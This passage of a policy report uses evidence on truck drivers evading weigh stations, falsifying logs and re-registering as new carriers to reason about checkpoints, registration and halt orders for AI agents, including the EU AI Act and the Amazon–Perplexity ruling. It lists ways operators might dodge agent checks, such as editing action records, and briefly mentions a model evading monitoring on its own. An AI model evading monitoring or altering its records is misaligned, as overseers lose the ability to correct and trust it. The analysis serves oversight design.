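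Cottrell also weighed trucks that passed one of the stations legally, because a sign directed trucks to keep going when the queue filled the entrance lane. About 8% of these trucks were overweight on a Friday and Saturday, but about half were on Sunday night. The station's staff suspected that drivers formed convoys with the lighter trucks in front to fill the queue, so that the heavy ones could get past. The weights fit that suspicion, although heavy loads may just be more common on Sunday nights. Cottrell recommended more weighing capacity and, until that was added, waving on the front of a convoy and calling in trucks from the middle.

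A Wisconsin study from the 1980s gives better evidence of detours because it compared traffic with a weigh station closed and open. According to the summary in *Investigation of Illegal Weigh Station Bypassing* (Brown, Martin and colleagues, 2022), truck traffic on the main side route rose by 32% when the station opened, and the overweight share of those trucks rose from 4% to 18%.

Southgate, Crabtree and colleagues (1993), in *Weigh Station Bypassing*, found no large shift of this kind in Kentucky. They monitored an interstate and three side roads for three weeks, and officers inspected trucks on the side roads during the middle week. Few trucks seemed to change route. About two-thirds of the trucks on the side roads were there because of where their trips started or ended. Officers found violations on 60% of the trucks they inspected and put 30% out of service. Trucks with a good reason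 to be on the side roads were just as likely to have violations as the others, so a truck with violations there was not necessarily avoiding inspection.

### The Oregon closure experiment

In 2001, Oregon closed the northbound Woodburn weigh station on Interstate 5 for more than two months while crews repaved its exit ramp. *Weight Enforcement and Evasion* (Strathman and Theisen, 2002) used the closure as an experiment. Sensors in the highway kept weighing trucks during the closure, and sensors on two nearby roads covered the most likely routes around the station.

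| | Before closure | During closure | After reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overweight trucks on Interstate 5 | 2.27% | 3.67% | 3.19% |
| Among members of the bypass programme | 2.07% | 3.10% | 3.06% |
| Among other trucks | 2.34% | 3.86% | 3.24% |
| Trucks a day on Highway 51 | 146 | 82 | 49 |
| Trucks a day on Ehlen Road | 115 | 143 | 291 |

If drivers had been using the side roads to avoid the station, traffic on those roads should have dropped during the closure and recovered afterwards. But traffic on Highway 51 kept falling after the station reopened, and traffic on Ehlen Road rose throughout, perhaps because of seasonal farm loads. Strathman and Theisen found no evidence of diversion in the counts. Drivers who wanted to avoid the station may have used other roads or waited for it to close, much as some carriers park their trucks during announced inspection campaigns.

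The rise in overweight trucks on the highway suggests that some carriers loaded more while the weigh station was closed. Strathman and Theisen considered the rise modest and gave three possible reasons why it was not larger. Oregon weighed more trucks and imposed heavier fines than most states, so one closed station may not have changed carriers' habits. Long-distance trucks still had to pass other stations along Interstate 5. About a quarter of the trucks belonged to the state's bypass programme, whose members were less likely to overload during the closure.

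The closure may also have removed less enforcement than it seems. In 2000 the station weighed about 95,000 trucks on its fixed scales and cleared about 89,000 more electronically, while the highway sensors recorded roughly 5,000 trucks a day in 2001. If those counts are complete, the station was checking only about a tenth of the trucks:

184,000 / (5,000 × 365) ≈ 10%

A driver who already expected to get past nine times in ten had little reason to behave differently once the station closed.

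Alternatively, the closure may have caused only part of the rise. The overweight share stayed at 3.19% after the station reopened, well above the original 2.27%. Carriers may have needed longer to readjust than the 18 days of data that remained, or loads may have been getting heavier over the summer for unrelated reasons. If the share would have reached 3.19% anyway, the closure added 0.48 percentage points, not 1.40. The experiment had no measurements from a similar highway where the station stayed open, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

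### Driving past an open station

Many drivers drive past a station instead of taking a detour. Brown and colleagues watched three Kentucky stations for four hours each between December 2021 and April 2022. They saw 50 of 1,218 trucks (4.1%) illegally drive past the first, 83 of 987 (8.4%) past the second, and 43 of 1,010 (4.3%) past the third.

At the first two stations, the researchers had the bypass programmes switched off, so every truck had to pull in. Some drivers who were used to skipping the stop may have driven past by mistake, and officers let one confused driver go with a warning. But the programmes ran normally at the third station, and the rate there was similar to the first station's.

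Brown and colleagues used the 4.1% rate to project 275,548 illegal bypasses across Kentucky in 2021. This projection is rough because it applies a rate from one busy interstate to the whole state, and the state's truck counts had gaps. For example, one database held 831,594 records from the bypass company PrePass, but PrePass itself reported 2.28 million.

The projection makes it possible to estimate what a driver risks. On a narrow financial view, driving past pays if:

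p × F < s

Here p is the chance of a citation, F is what the citation costs and s is the saving from not stopping. Brown and colleagues assume 500 citations a year, so there is one for every 551 bypasses, which they express as 551 uncited drivers for each one cited. They put the cost of a citation at $218, made up of a $25 fine, $143 in court costs and $50 for other violations found at the same time. The expected penalty is then:

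$218 / 551 ≈ $0.40

Officers actually issued 382 citations in 2021, which would bring the expected penalty down to about 30 cents.

Stopping costs a good deal more than that. Lockridge (2016), in *Drivewyze Calculates Money Saved by Bypassing Weigh Stations*, traces the often-quoted figure of $8.68 a stop to a 2007 study sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. It was still in use in 2025, when PrePass Safety Alliance's *PrePass Fact Sheet Kentucky* (2025) credited 18.2 million legal bypasses with saving $158.2 million, or $8.68 each. A Kentucky driver who ran the scale would therefore save about 22 times the expected penalty. For the two to balance, a citation would have to cost:

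$8.68 × 551 ≈ $4,780

The answer depends heavily on how many drivers evade:

| Assumed evasion rate | Bypasses per citation | Expected penalty | Penalty that balances $8.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 134 | $1.62 | $1,170 |
| 4.1% | 551 | $0.40 | $4,780 |
| 8.4% | 1,129 | $0.19 | $9,800 |

Brown and colleagues chose the 1% rate as a cautious lower limit and did not observe it. They suggest raising the fine from $25 to $500, but at the middle rate this would increase the expected penalty to only $1.26.

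The saving is uncertain too. Drivewyze, which sells a bypass service, told Lockridge that a stop cost $9.26 on average, but half of the stops it measured took 78 seconds or less. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mobile-Based Weigh Station Saved Freight Fleets an Average of Seven Minutes* (2026) puts the saving at $10.65 per bypass, which would raise the balancing penalty to about $5,870. But the same summary reports a total of $12.46 billion saved over more than 1.6 billion bypasses, which is less than $7.80 per bypass.

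For a truck with a serious fault, s also includes the risk of a halt. Suppose an inspector would have one chance in 50 of finding the fault, and the halt would cost $1,600, the amount implied by FMCSA's estimate for English-proficiency orders. Avoiding the station is then worth another $32, and the balancing penalty is:

($8.68 + $32) × 551 ≈ $22,400

A judge is unlikely to impose a fine of that size for missing a weigh station.

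At all three stations, more than nine in ten trucks still pulled in, even though bypassing was cheaper by this arithmetic. Many drivers presumably obey the law without calculating the expected penalty. The $218 also leaves out lost time, repairs and damage to the carrier's safety record, in which FMCSA rates the severity of illegal bypassing at 5 out of 10. Expected penalties explain why the fine fails to deter a determined minority better than they explain why everyone else complies.

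Many drivers stopped for illegal bypassing in Kentucky may simply have been in a hurry, although Brown and colleagues assumed that most evaders were hiding violations. Officers there made 2,616 such stops from 2017 to 2021 and recorded about two other violations per stop, but many of these concerned taxes or paperwork. Driver and vehicle safety violations came to about 1.4 per stop, the same as the national average for inspections in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the categories may not match exactly and ordinary inspections also single out suspicious trucks.

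### False driving logs

A driver can also pull into the station as instructed but present false records. US truck drivers generally record their working time on an electronic logging device, and a driver who hides some of those hours can drive further and earn more.

Roadcheck's driver inspections in 2026 focused on tampering with these devices. Overdrive reports 266 out-of-service violations for false logs and 146 for tampering. A new code separates ordinary false entries, such as recording a work trip as personal driving, from logs fabricated through remote access to the device's records.

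Inspectors found tampering in about one in 365 of the event's 53,271 driver inspections. The true rate is probably higher, since a good forgery looks like a clean log. Overdrive also reports 281 tampering violations from only 115 driver inspections in Arizona. Inspectors there presumably concentrated on drivers they already suspected, but the number suggests that training and attention greatly affect how much tampering they find.

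Chasing trucks that skip inspection does not catch drivers who stop and present false logs. To catch them, inspectors need a record that the carrier cannot edit. For example, some weigh-station cameras stamp each image with the date and time, and an image of a truck on the road at 3 a.m. would contradict a log that lists the driver as asleep.

### Chameleon carriers

A carrier with a bad record or an order against it can sometimes register again as a new company, known in trucking as a chameleon carrier. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2009 that some bus companies had done this after out-of-service orders. CBS News quotes GAO's conclusion that they wanted "to evade fines and avoid performing the necessary corrective actions". GAO warned that the true number was probably higher, because it had counted only companies whose registration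 details matched exactly.

GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) extended the search to all carriers. GAO looked for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an earlier carrier, and checked whether the earlier carrier had a motive to disappear, such as a history of safety violations. It found 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Eighteen percent of these suspected chameleons were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that crashes involving suspected chameleons killed 217 people and injured 3,561 from 2005 to 2010.

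A match does not prove deception, since a relative may honestly take over a failed company's address and trucks. But the crash figures suggest that the old record was still informative under the new name, and inspectors lose that information if they treat the company as a newcomer. FMCSA gives carriers without data a middle score, which limits what a bad carrier gains by starting again, but that score is still better than its old one.

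When GAO reported in 2012, FMCSA vetted only new bus companies and household movers, about 2% of applicants. FMCSA then built a screening method like GAO's and extended it to all new applicants in February 2016. GAO had also pointed to problems that better screening would not fix: low maximum fines, a slow legal process and uncertainty about what FMCSA had to prove.

Chameleon carriers are still a problem. Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers' true colors* reports that in April 2026 the television programme *60 Minutes* cited figures from the data company Fusable that chameleon carriers are four times as likely to be in severe crashes. GAO's ratio was three, but GAO and Fusable may define chameleon carriers differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that these carriers have become more dangerous.

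FMCSA has since introduced a new registration system, Motus. In September 2026, the agency paused enforcement of the updates that carriers must file every two years while it stabilised the system, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026). It also warned carriers about fake Motus websites. Out-of-date registrations would make it harder to match new applicants with old carriers, so the pause may temporarily weaken screening.

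*Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) compares two bills before Congress, the SAFE and REVOKE Acts, that take different approaches to detecting repeat offenders. The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary immediately inactivate certain carriers' registration numbers, according to *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (FleetOwner, 2026). That would address the slow legal process, but a mistaken match could immediately put an honest carrier out of business.

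### What has reduced evasion

Pursuit changes the arithmetic most directly. Kentucky has fewer enforcement officers than it used to, and the civilian inspectors at its weigh stations may not chase a truck. On the two observation days with extra officers, police stopped 20 of the 133 drivers who ran the scale and cited 19 of them. At that rate the expected penalty is:

(19 / 133) × $218 ≈ $31

This is well above $8.68. However, it had no clear effect within the day. The share of trucks driving past fell from 5.8% in the morning to 2.1% in the afternoon at one station, but rose from 5.1% to 11.8% at the other. Several police agencies told Brown and colleagues that word spreads among drivers once officers start chasing them, which is plausible but not a measurement.

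Cameras could raise the odds of a citation with far fewer officers. If half of all illegal bypasses led to a citation, a penalty of $17.36 would balance the $8.68 saving, and Kentucky's existing $25 fine would be enough even without adding court costs. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, 25 of 37 jurisdictions used some technology to detect evaders. Only one had a law that allowed automatic citations, and it wasn't issuing any.

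Patrolling every route around a weigh station also helps. When police did this in the Wisconsin study, truck traffic on the main side route fell by 51%, although traffic on smaller roads increased. Drivers warn each other quickly. Cottrell reports that a mobile weighing crew may find many overweight trucks in its first hour and almost none after that. Southgate and colleagues therefore recommend random visits to side roads, with no more than 24 hours in one place.

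Strathman and Theisen compared overweight citations in 48 states. A 10% higher fine was associated with about 2.9% fewer citations. In a second version of the analysis, 10% more weighings on portable scales was associated with about 2.5% more citations, roughly six times the increase associated with 10% more weighings at fixed stations. They describe the weighing results as reductions in citations, but the coefficients are positive. Portable scales therefore seem better than fixed stations at catching overweight trucks, but the comparison does not show that they deter more overloading.

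Legal bypass rewards carriers with good records by saving them time at every station, and they may behave better to keep it. One truck in Minnesota passed the same scale 14 times a day, and Drivewyze told Lockridge that skipping the stops saved its owner $2,000 a month. Losing that saving would cost the owner far more than a $218 citation. A truck that legally skips 551 stops a year would lose about $4,780 if the programme suspended it for a year, as much as the balancing penalty for Kentucky.

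The evidence that this reward changes behaviour is thin. During the Oregon closure, the overweight share rose by 1.03 percentage points among members of the bypass programme and by 1.52 among other trucks. Members may have kept to the weight limits to protect their privilege, but law-abiding carriers may also have been more likely to join. In Kentucky, Brown and colleagues saw enrolled drivers regularly ignore instructions to pull in. They suggest that the state discuss probation or sanctions with the bypass companies, since drivers have little reason to comply if they can't lose the privilege.

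Some evasion could be reduced without punishment, through clearer signs and longer ramps. Drivers may miss a poorly placed sign, and several Kentucky stations have such short ramps that a queue automatically switches the sign to "closed".

### What this suggests for agent operators

Nobody appears to have measured how often the operators of AI agents avoid checks, so applying the truck evidence to them is an inference. The same inequality gives a starting point. Suppose the bicycle shop has to register its purchasing agent, and a check on each payment costs the shop €2 in delay. If inspectors detect one unregistered payment in 1,000, the penalty has to exceed:

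€2 × 1,000 = €2,000

Making checks faster may be easier than raising fines. If an automatic check costs the shop only one cent, a €10 penalty is enough to deter evasion. A faster check removes the motive for operators who are in a hurry, but not for those who expect the check to find something.

A fixed penalty may not deter evasion, because an agent can do so much work between inspections. Trucks have this problem to a lesser degree. Suppose a regulator looks for unregistered agents once a year and charges a single penalty of €3,000. A shop that makes 10,000 payments saves €20,000 by staying unregistered, so it comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught. To deter it, the penalty would have to grow with the number of unregistered payments, or the regulator would have to detect the agent before the savings exceeded the penalty.

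The table sets out ways an operator might avoid checks, with remedies that the truck record suggests.

| Way round the checks | Truck counterpart | Possible remedy | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an unregistered agent | Driving past the scale | Fast checks and higher limits for registered agents | Agents that look like a person using a browser |
| Editing the agent's action record | Tampering with a driving log | Comparison with a bank's or website's own records | Actions that nobody else recorded |
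| Opening a new account after a ban | Chameleon carrier | Matching applicants with banned operators | Operators using someone else's identity |
| Running an open model on private hardware | Road with no weigh station | Checks at the services the agent uses | Agents that need no checked service |
| Buying access through a reseller | Running under another carrier's number | Resellers that identify and answer for their customers | Resellers beyond the law's reach |

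**New accounts.** GAO's two-part test would also work well for operators that return after a ban. A developer or marketplace could check whether an applicant's payment details or owners match those of a banned operator, and examine any matches before opening an account. Matching alone would produce false alarms, since two honest shops may share an address or an accountant. The motive test narrows the list to applicants linked to an operator that had a reason to seek a new identity.

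Making a new identity less valuable than an old one in good standing would also help. The marketplace could limit a new operator's agents to €200 an order for three months and then raise the limit. An operator banned for fraud would have to behave well for three months each time it came back. But honest newcomers would face the same delay, which favours established businesses.

**Open models.** An operator that runs an openly available model on its own hardware has no developer account to lose. Many operators choose such models for ordinary reasons, such as lower cost or keeping customers' data on their own machines, so using one should not count as evidence of evasion. Most of the Kentucky trucks on side roads likewise had a legitimate reason for their route. It is better to check where the agent acts. The shop's bank can ask for approval of a large payment whichever model prepared it, just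 as a patrol can weigh a truck on a side road.

A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, so the developer may see only the reseller's account. Banning that account also cuts off innocent customers, and harmful ones can move to another reseller. Developers could require resellers to verify who their customers are and pass on an identifier for each, so that the developer could ban a single customer. The threat of losing wholesale access would give a legitimate reseller a strong reason to cooperate, but it would have much less effect on a criminal selling access through stolen accounts.

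Criminals could use open models or resold access to run agents that break into computers. They are unlikely to register an agent or pay a fine, so penalties and rewards would have little effect on them. Protection at the target still works, because a well-secured server can block an intruder without knowing which model it is using or who is paying for it. Registration is more useful for the large number of ordinary operators who might cut corners. If most of them register, unregistered agents will also be easier to spot where identification is compulsory. A model may also evade monitoring without its operator intending it to, and incentives aimed at the operator reduce this only by giving the operator a reason to contain the model.

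**Rewards for good operators.** A marketplace could let registered agents with good records place orders after only an identity check. If that saves an operator €2 on each of 10,000 orders a year, losing the privilege for a year would cost it €20,000, and operators with more orders would lose more. To avoid repeating Kentucky's experience with enrolled trucks, the marketplace would need to keep inspecting some of these agents at random and suspend the privilege when an operator ignores a request for a full check.

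Evasion also depends on a checkpoint's capacity. The Virginia station let heavy trucks through because lighter ones had filled the queue. An agent checkpoint that lets traffic through unchecked when busy would give operators a reason to wait for busy periods or create them. Holding payments until the checkpoint catches up removes that reason but delays honest operators.

A body that ran several checkpoints could measure evasion better than the Oregon study did. It could suspend one routine check, such as the one for registration, at randomly chosen checkpoints for a few days at a time, while still recording traffic and refusing plainly fraudulent payments. If unregistered payments rose where the check was off and fell when it returned, but stayed the same at the other checkpoints, the check was probably deterring such payments. If they rose at a neighbouring bank whenever the check was on,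 operators were using that bank to avoid the check.

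## Who may order a halt, who lifts it and whether it holds

A carrier can ignore an inspector's order to halt a truck, and no federal rule requires the inspector to stay and see the repair made. Whether the carrier obeys depends on what it would lose by disobeying and whether the next inspector knows about the order. AI agents raise a more basic problem, because few public officials have the power to halt one.

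### Three levels of authority over trucks

A state inspector can stop one truck or driver. FMCSA can stop a whole carrier after a notice and a waiting period, or immediately if the carrier is an imminent hazard.

| | Roadside order | Order after an unsatisfactory safety rating | Imminent-hazard order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | State inspector or FMCSA agent | FMCSA | FMCSA |
| Threshold | A serious fault in one vehicle or driver | An unsatisfactory rating for the carrier | Violations that make serious injury or death substantially more likely |
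| Takes effect | Immediately | After 45 or 60 days | Immediately |
| Review | Afterwards | During the waiting period | Afterwards, on a fast schedule |
| Way back to work | Repair or rest | Proof that the carrier has corrected the problems | Written release from FMCSA |

The federal regulations give roadside powers to FMCSA's special agents, but state officers carry out about 98% of inspections, under state laws that largely match the federal ones. eCFR's *Drivers ordered out of service* lists two working-time grounds for halting a driver: too many hours on duty, and no up-to-date record of hours for that day and the previous seven. A driver whose record lacks only that day and the day before gets a chance to complete it. Once the driver has had the required time off, the order ends without anyone's approval. A carrier that thinks the inspector was wrong can request a correction to the inspection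 record through FMCSA's DataQs system, but by then the truck has already been delayed.

The California Highway Patrol's *Federal Out-of-Service Orders* (2023) lists seven types of carrier-wide order. For US carriers, five types stop only interstate work, including orders for unpaid fines and for refusing the safety audit required of new carriers. The other two, for an unsatisfactory rating or an imminent hazard, stop in-state work too. Under Part 385 of the federal regulations, most freight carriers have 60 days between the notice of a proposed unsatisfactory rating and the order to stop, while carriers of passengers or placarded hazardous materials have 45.

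FMCSA can use its imminent-hazard power without the waiting period. The regulation, which J. J. Keller's *Imminent hazard* (2024) reproduces, covers any condition that "substantially increases the likelihood of serious injury or death if not discontinued immediately". FMCSA may restrict the carrier's business only as much as necessary to remove the hazard. Trucks already on the road may continue to their next scheduled stop where the cargo can be safely secured, unless FMCSA specifically orders a truck to stop immediately.

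### The order against J and J Transportation

In February 2016, a regional FMCSA official used the power against a small Massachusetts carrier in an order titled *J and J Transportation IHOOS*, whose appendix lists three trucks. The carrier had no maintenance programme, and its owner admitted that he had never checked drivers' hours and did not know how. Inspectors had put 33% of its vehicles out of service over the previous year, about 1.5 times the national average.

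The order took effect immediately, but FMCSA had been slow to issue it. A safety audit in October 2015 had already found violations. Inspectors cited one of the drivers for false logs on 20 October and again on 2 December, and two days later the same driver had a fatal crash while over the legal hours. FMCSA opened its investigation on about 9 February, more than two months after the crash. FMCSA can move faster, and FreightWaves' *Texas carrier declared imminent hazard after fatal crash, violations* describes a carrier that the agency ordered to stop four days after a crash killed one of the carrier's drivers.

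J and J had eight hours to report where each truck was, and it could not move them, even by tow, without written approval. It also could not continue under another company's name. To get the order lifted, it had to complete nine remedial steps, such as setting up drug testing and proving that it had repaired every vehicle. The owners also had to identify the cause of the failures and certify that they had carried out a safety plan. Lifting the order would not restore the carrier's registration, and it had to apply for that separately.

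The carrier could ask for a review but had to obey in the meantime. Under the regulation, the review must occur within ten days of the order. Under the terms of the order itself, the review only has to begin within ten days of a request, and it may take longer. The difference could determine whether a company with three trucks and no income survives a mistaken order.

### Who pays for inspection, and what disobedience costs

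Federal grants pay for much of the states' work. FMCSA distributes more than $463 million a year through the Motor Carrier Safety Assistance Program, FreightWaves reports. That is about $157 for each state inspection in 2023, although the grants also cover other work. The grant formula uses road miles, traffic, population and fuel consumption, and states can earn extra by cutting fatal crash rates and uploading inspection data. Neither the formula nor the extra money depends on whether carriers obey inspectors' orders.

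The federal government requires states to have and enforce laws against violating out-of-service orders, according to eCFR's *Violation of out-of-service orders*. It mainly uses funding to press states to comply. In 2025, the transportation secretary threatened to withhold $50 million from California, New Mexico and Washington over the English-proficiency rule.

A carrier that lets a truck run before the required repairs faces a fine of up to $23,647 each time, and the driver faces $2,364, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 386*, a copy of one federal penalty schedule. The fine for defying an imminent-hazard order is up to $34,116 a day. A second schedule, in J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 386* (2026), sets minimum fines for people with commercial licences of $3,961 for a first conviction and $7,924 for later ones. An employer that knowingly lets such a driver work during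 an order can be fined $7,155 to $39,615. The driver can also lose the licence for up to a year after a first offence.

These fines are far larger than Kentucky's $25 for driving past a weigh station, but they deter only if somebody notices the violation. FMCSA's cost estimate for stopping a driver implies that obeying an order costs a carrier about $1,600. If p is the chance of being caught and the carrier looks only at money, it gains by disobeying when p × fine is less than $1,600. That gives these break-even chances:

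$1,600 / $7,155 ≈ 22%

$1,600 / $39,615 ≈ 4%

At the minimum fine, the carrier comes out ahead unless it expects to be caught more than about one time in five.

### Orders that the next inspector does not see

Nobody seems to have measured the chance that officers will catch a driver who is already under a roadside out-of-service order, but a dispute in August 2025 suggested that it is low. The US Department of Transportation accused New Mexico of letting seven drivers go after earlier inspections had put them out of service for poor English. Troy Weisler, chief of the New Mexico State Police, replied that officers had "no easily accessible way" to know about an earlier order, according to Overdrive's *Why state police are letting drivers placed OOS for English violations go* (2025). The transportation secretary called a past order a "flashing light" that inspectors should follow up.

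Overdrive concluded that federal officials might have confused carrier-wide orders with roadside orders against a driver or vehicle, after Adrienne Gildea, CVSA's deputy executive director, explained the difference. An inspector who looks up a truck automatically gets an alert if its carrier is under a carrier-wide order, but not for earlier roadside orders. To find those, the inspector has to open each past inspection report separately, which Gildea called impractical at the roadside.

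When an officer in California enters a carrier's registration number, the software checks several federal databases. If the carrier is under a carrier-wide order, it displays a warning and fills in the violation. An officer who thinks the order doesn't apply has to record the reason, and a supervisor reviews it. Police may also impound the truck. Nothing in this design is specific to carrier-wide orders, so the lack of a similar alert for roadside orders seems to be more a gap in the data systems than a technical limit.

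Gildea also pointed out that inspectors assess the truck's current condition, so they will check the brakes regardless of any earlier report. This reasoning works for brakes, which an inspector can measure again, but less well for a driver who was ordered to rest at midnight and appears at another station at 3 a.m. with a false log. An inspector can also repeat an English proficiency test, but federal guidance calls for one only if the driver gives some reason for doubt.

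Investigators can also catch a violation when they review a carrier's past year of inspections. FreightWaves counts about 12,300 such reviews in 2024 for roughly 800,000 carriers, or 1.5%, and calculates that a carrier could go 65 years without one. That is an average, and the worst carriers probably wait less because FMCSA concentrates on those with bad records. Still, an investigator may arrive late. In August 2015, an inspector put a J and J driver out of service for driving with a suspended licence. The owner claimed to have fired the driver that day, but FMCSA's investigator found the driver still working for the company six months later.

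Repair forms used to provide a weak check, but since July 2026 carriers have had to return them only to states that ask. All seven public comments supported the change, which CVSA had proposed. One commenter asked FMCSA to publish a list of the states that still want the form, but the agency declined and told carriers to check with each state. The change covers only vehicles, so a carrier whose driver was stopped over working hours must still send FMCSA a statement within 15 days explaining what it did.

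A signed form was useful because the carrier had to make a specific claim, and falsely certifying a repair carries the same fine as running the defective truck. The form never proved that the repair was done. In states that don't ask for the form, an official will now see it only during an investigation.

### What public authorities can do about an AI agent

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving public authorities the power to halt agents. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds that an AI system breaks the Act and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights can require the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline the authority sets, at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can itself ban or restrict the system. The Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching the market, so only a recall, which can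 include disabling systems already in use, would stop an agent that is already working.

Article 93 gives the European Commission a similar power over general-purpose models, which most agents run on. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The Act originally set the same date for most of its rules on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, an authority cannot halt a system for breaking them.

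These powers resemble a product recall more than a roadside stop. If the bicycle shop's agent kept paying forged invoices, the loss would mostly be the shop's money, which may not count as a threat to health, safety or fundamental rights. Even if it did, in 15 working days the agent could pay every invoice the shop receives that month.

The main US state laws on advanced AI rely on disclosure. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison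 Foerster.

None of these duties lets an official order a running agent to stop. A report of a serious incident might prompt a developer to act, or a state's lawyers to seek a court order under another law. But the three laws cover developers of the largest models, so the bicycle shop would not have to report anything. In trucking terms, the laws require reports from the manufacturer but place no duties on the carrier and set up no weigh station.

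### Private halts and the Amazon lawsuit

Private companies can act much faster. The developer can stop answering the agent's requests, the cloud host can close the shop's account, and the bank can decline a payment. They usually rely on a contract the shop accepted when it signed up. A website can also refuse requests from an agent whose operator never agreed to a contract, but only if it can recognise the agent.

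Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerns Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Comet entered the store anyway, without the standard label that would have identified the AI agent and let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On 9 March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. The judge suspended the order for a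 week, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then suspended the order until it could rule.

The appeals court overturned the order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned in these steps:

1. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, which means a person or company. The assistant is a tool, so it cannot break the law itself.
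2. Access means getting into the computer system. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly.
3. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.
4. Because the law also carries criminal penalties, courts must resolve real ambiguity against liability. Amazon's reading might even make ordinary users accomplices to a crime.

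On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon to have the assistant barred (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues with an amended complaint, in which Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That could matter because Smith limited the decision to the facts before the court at the time and left open whether Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's systems.

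The ruling limits only one legal means of stopping agents. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate its store through its terms of service, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. The decision does not force websites to admit agents. By September, Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent.

Much of the reasoning depends on Comet running in a browser on the user's own machine. An agent that ran on its developer's servers and contacted Amazon from there would be harder to describe as the user's tool, although no court has settled that question. The case also shows why a provider may not want to identify its agent. A label would have made Comet easier to hold to account, but it would also have let a competitor block it.

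### Public and private halts compared

| Who halts | Speed | Basis for the power | Where to appeal | What a wrongful halt stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State truck inspector | Minutes | State law and published criteria | DataQs, afterwards | One truck or driver |
| FMCSA, imminent hazard | Immediate once issued | Federal law | Formal review, while the order stands | Up to the whole carrier |
| EU authority | Up to 15 working days for the company to comply | AI Act | National courts | A whole AI product |
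| US court | Four months in Amazon's case | The law the plaintiff relies on | A higher court | Whatever the order covers |
| Developer or cloud host | Seconds | Contract | Usually the same company | All of an operator's agents there |
| Website or bank | Seconds | Contract, or control of its own system | Usually the same company | One action or one service |

The private halts are the only ones fast enough to stop a forged payment, but they give the operator the least protection. If a developer's software wrongly flags the bicycle shop as a fraudster, the shop loses all its agents at once and has to appeal to the company that made the mistake. The company may not give a reason, since explaining how it detects fraud would also help real fraudsters. Switching to another developer is a partial remedy, and a weaker one if only a few companies offer suitable models.

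Halts ordered by FMCSA and Amazon also differ in legitimacy. FMCSA must cite a law and evidence about a particular carrier. Amazon sells its own AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to keep out Perplexity's, whatever security risks it may also see. The appeals court found the evidence for those risks weak. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them, and the court noted that only one of the risks the expert described involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon.

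The lawsuit shows that independent review can matter a great deal but is slow. Without the suspension, the March order would have kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon for five months before the appeals court decided that the order was unjustified. The first judge had refused Perplexity's request to make Amazon post a bond, which is money set aside to compensate the other side if an order turns out to be wrong, so only the suspension protected Perplexity from losses caused by the mistake.

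Who may order a halt should probably depend on how much it stops. A bank should be able to refuse one suspicious payment without asking anyone, since a mistake does little harm and the shop can phone to resolve it. Stopping every agent an operator runs, across many services, does enough damage that the order should come from a public body that gives reasons and answers to a court. A developer's decision to cut off an operator falls between the two. It could take effect at once, as an imminent-hazard order does, if the operator then had a right to a quick review by someone outside the developer's company.

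### What an order against an agent would need

FMCSA's order against J and J is a useful model because it contains most of what an operator would need to know. The right-hand column adapts it to the bicycle shop's agent, which has paid two forged invoices. No AI law sets out such an order, so these entries are suggestions.

| Element | J and J Transportation | The bicycle shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
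| Named issuer | A regional FMCSA official | An official at a payments regulator, with a digital signature |
| Stated grounds | Specific violations, with dates for many | Two payments to accounts that did not match the supplier file |
| Scope | All the carrier's commercial vehicles | Every copy of the agent that can make payments, but no others |
| Safe stopping point | Next scheduled stop | After recording any order already placed |
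| Register | Carrier's registration number | Operator's identifier, which banks check before paying |
| Time limit | None | 72 hours, unless a reviewer confirms the order |
| Test for release | Nine remedial steps and written approval | A set number of test invoices handled correctly |

A signature matters more on an order to halt an agent than on an order to halt a truck, because a driver can see the uniformed inspector, while an agent receives the order as a message. A criminal who could forge such an order might stop a competitor's agents, or switch off a fraud-detection agent just before committing fraud.

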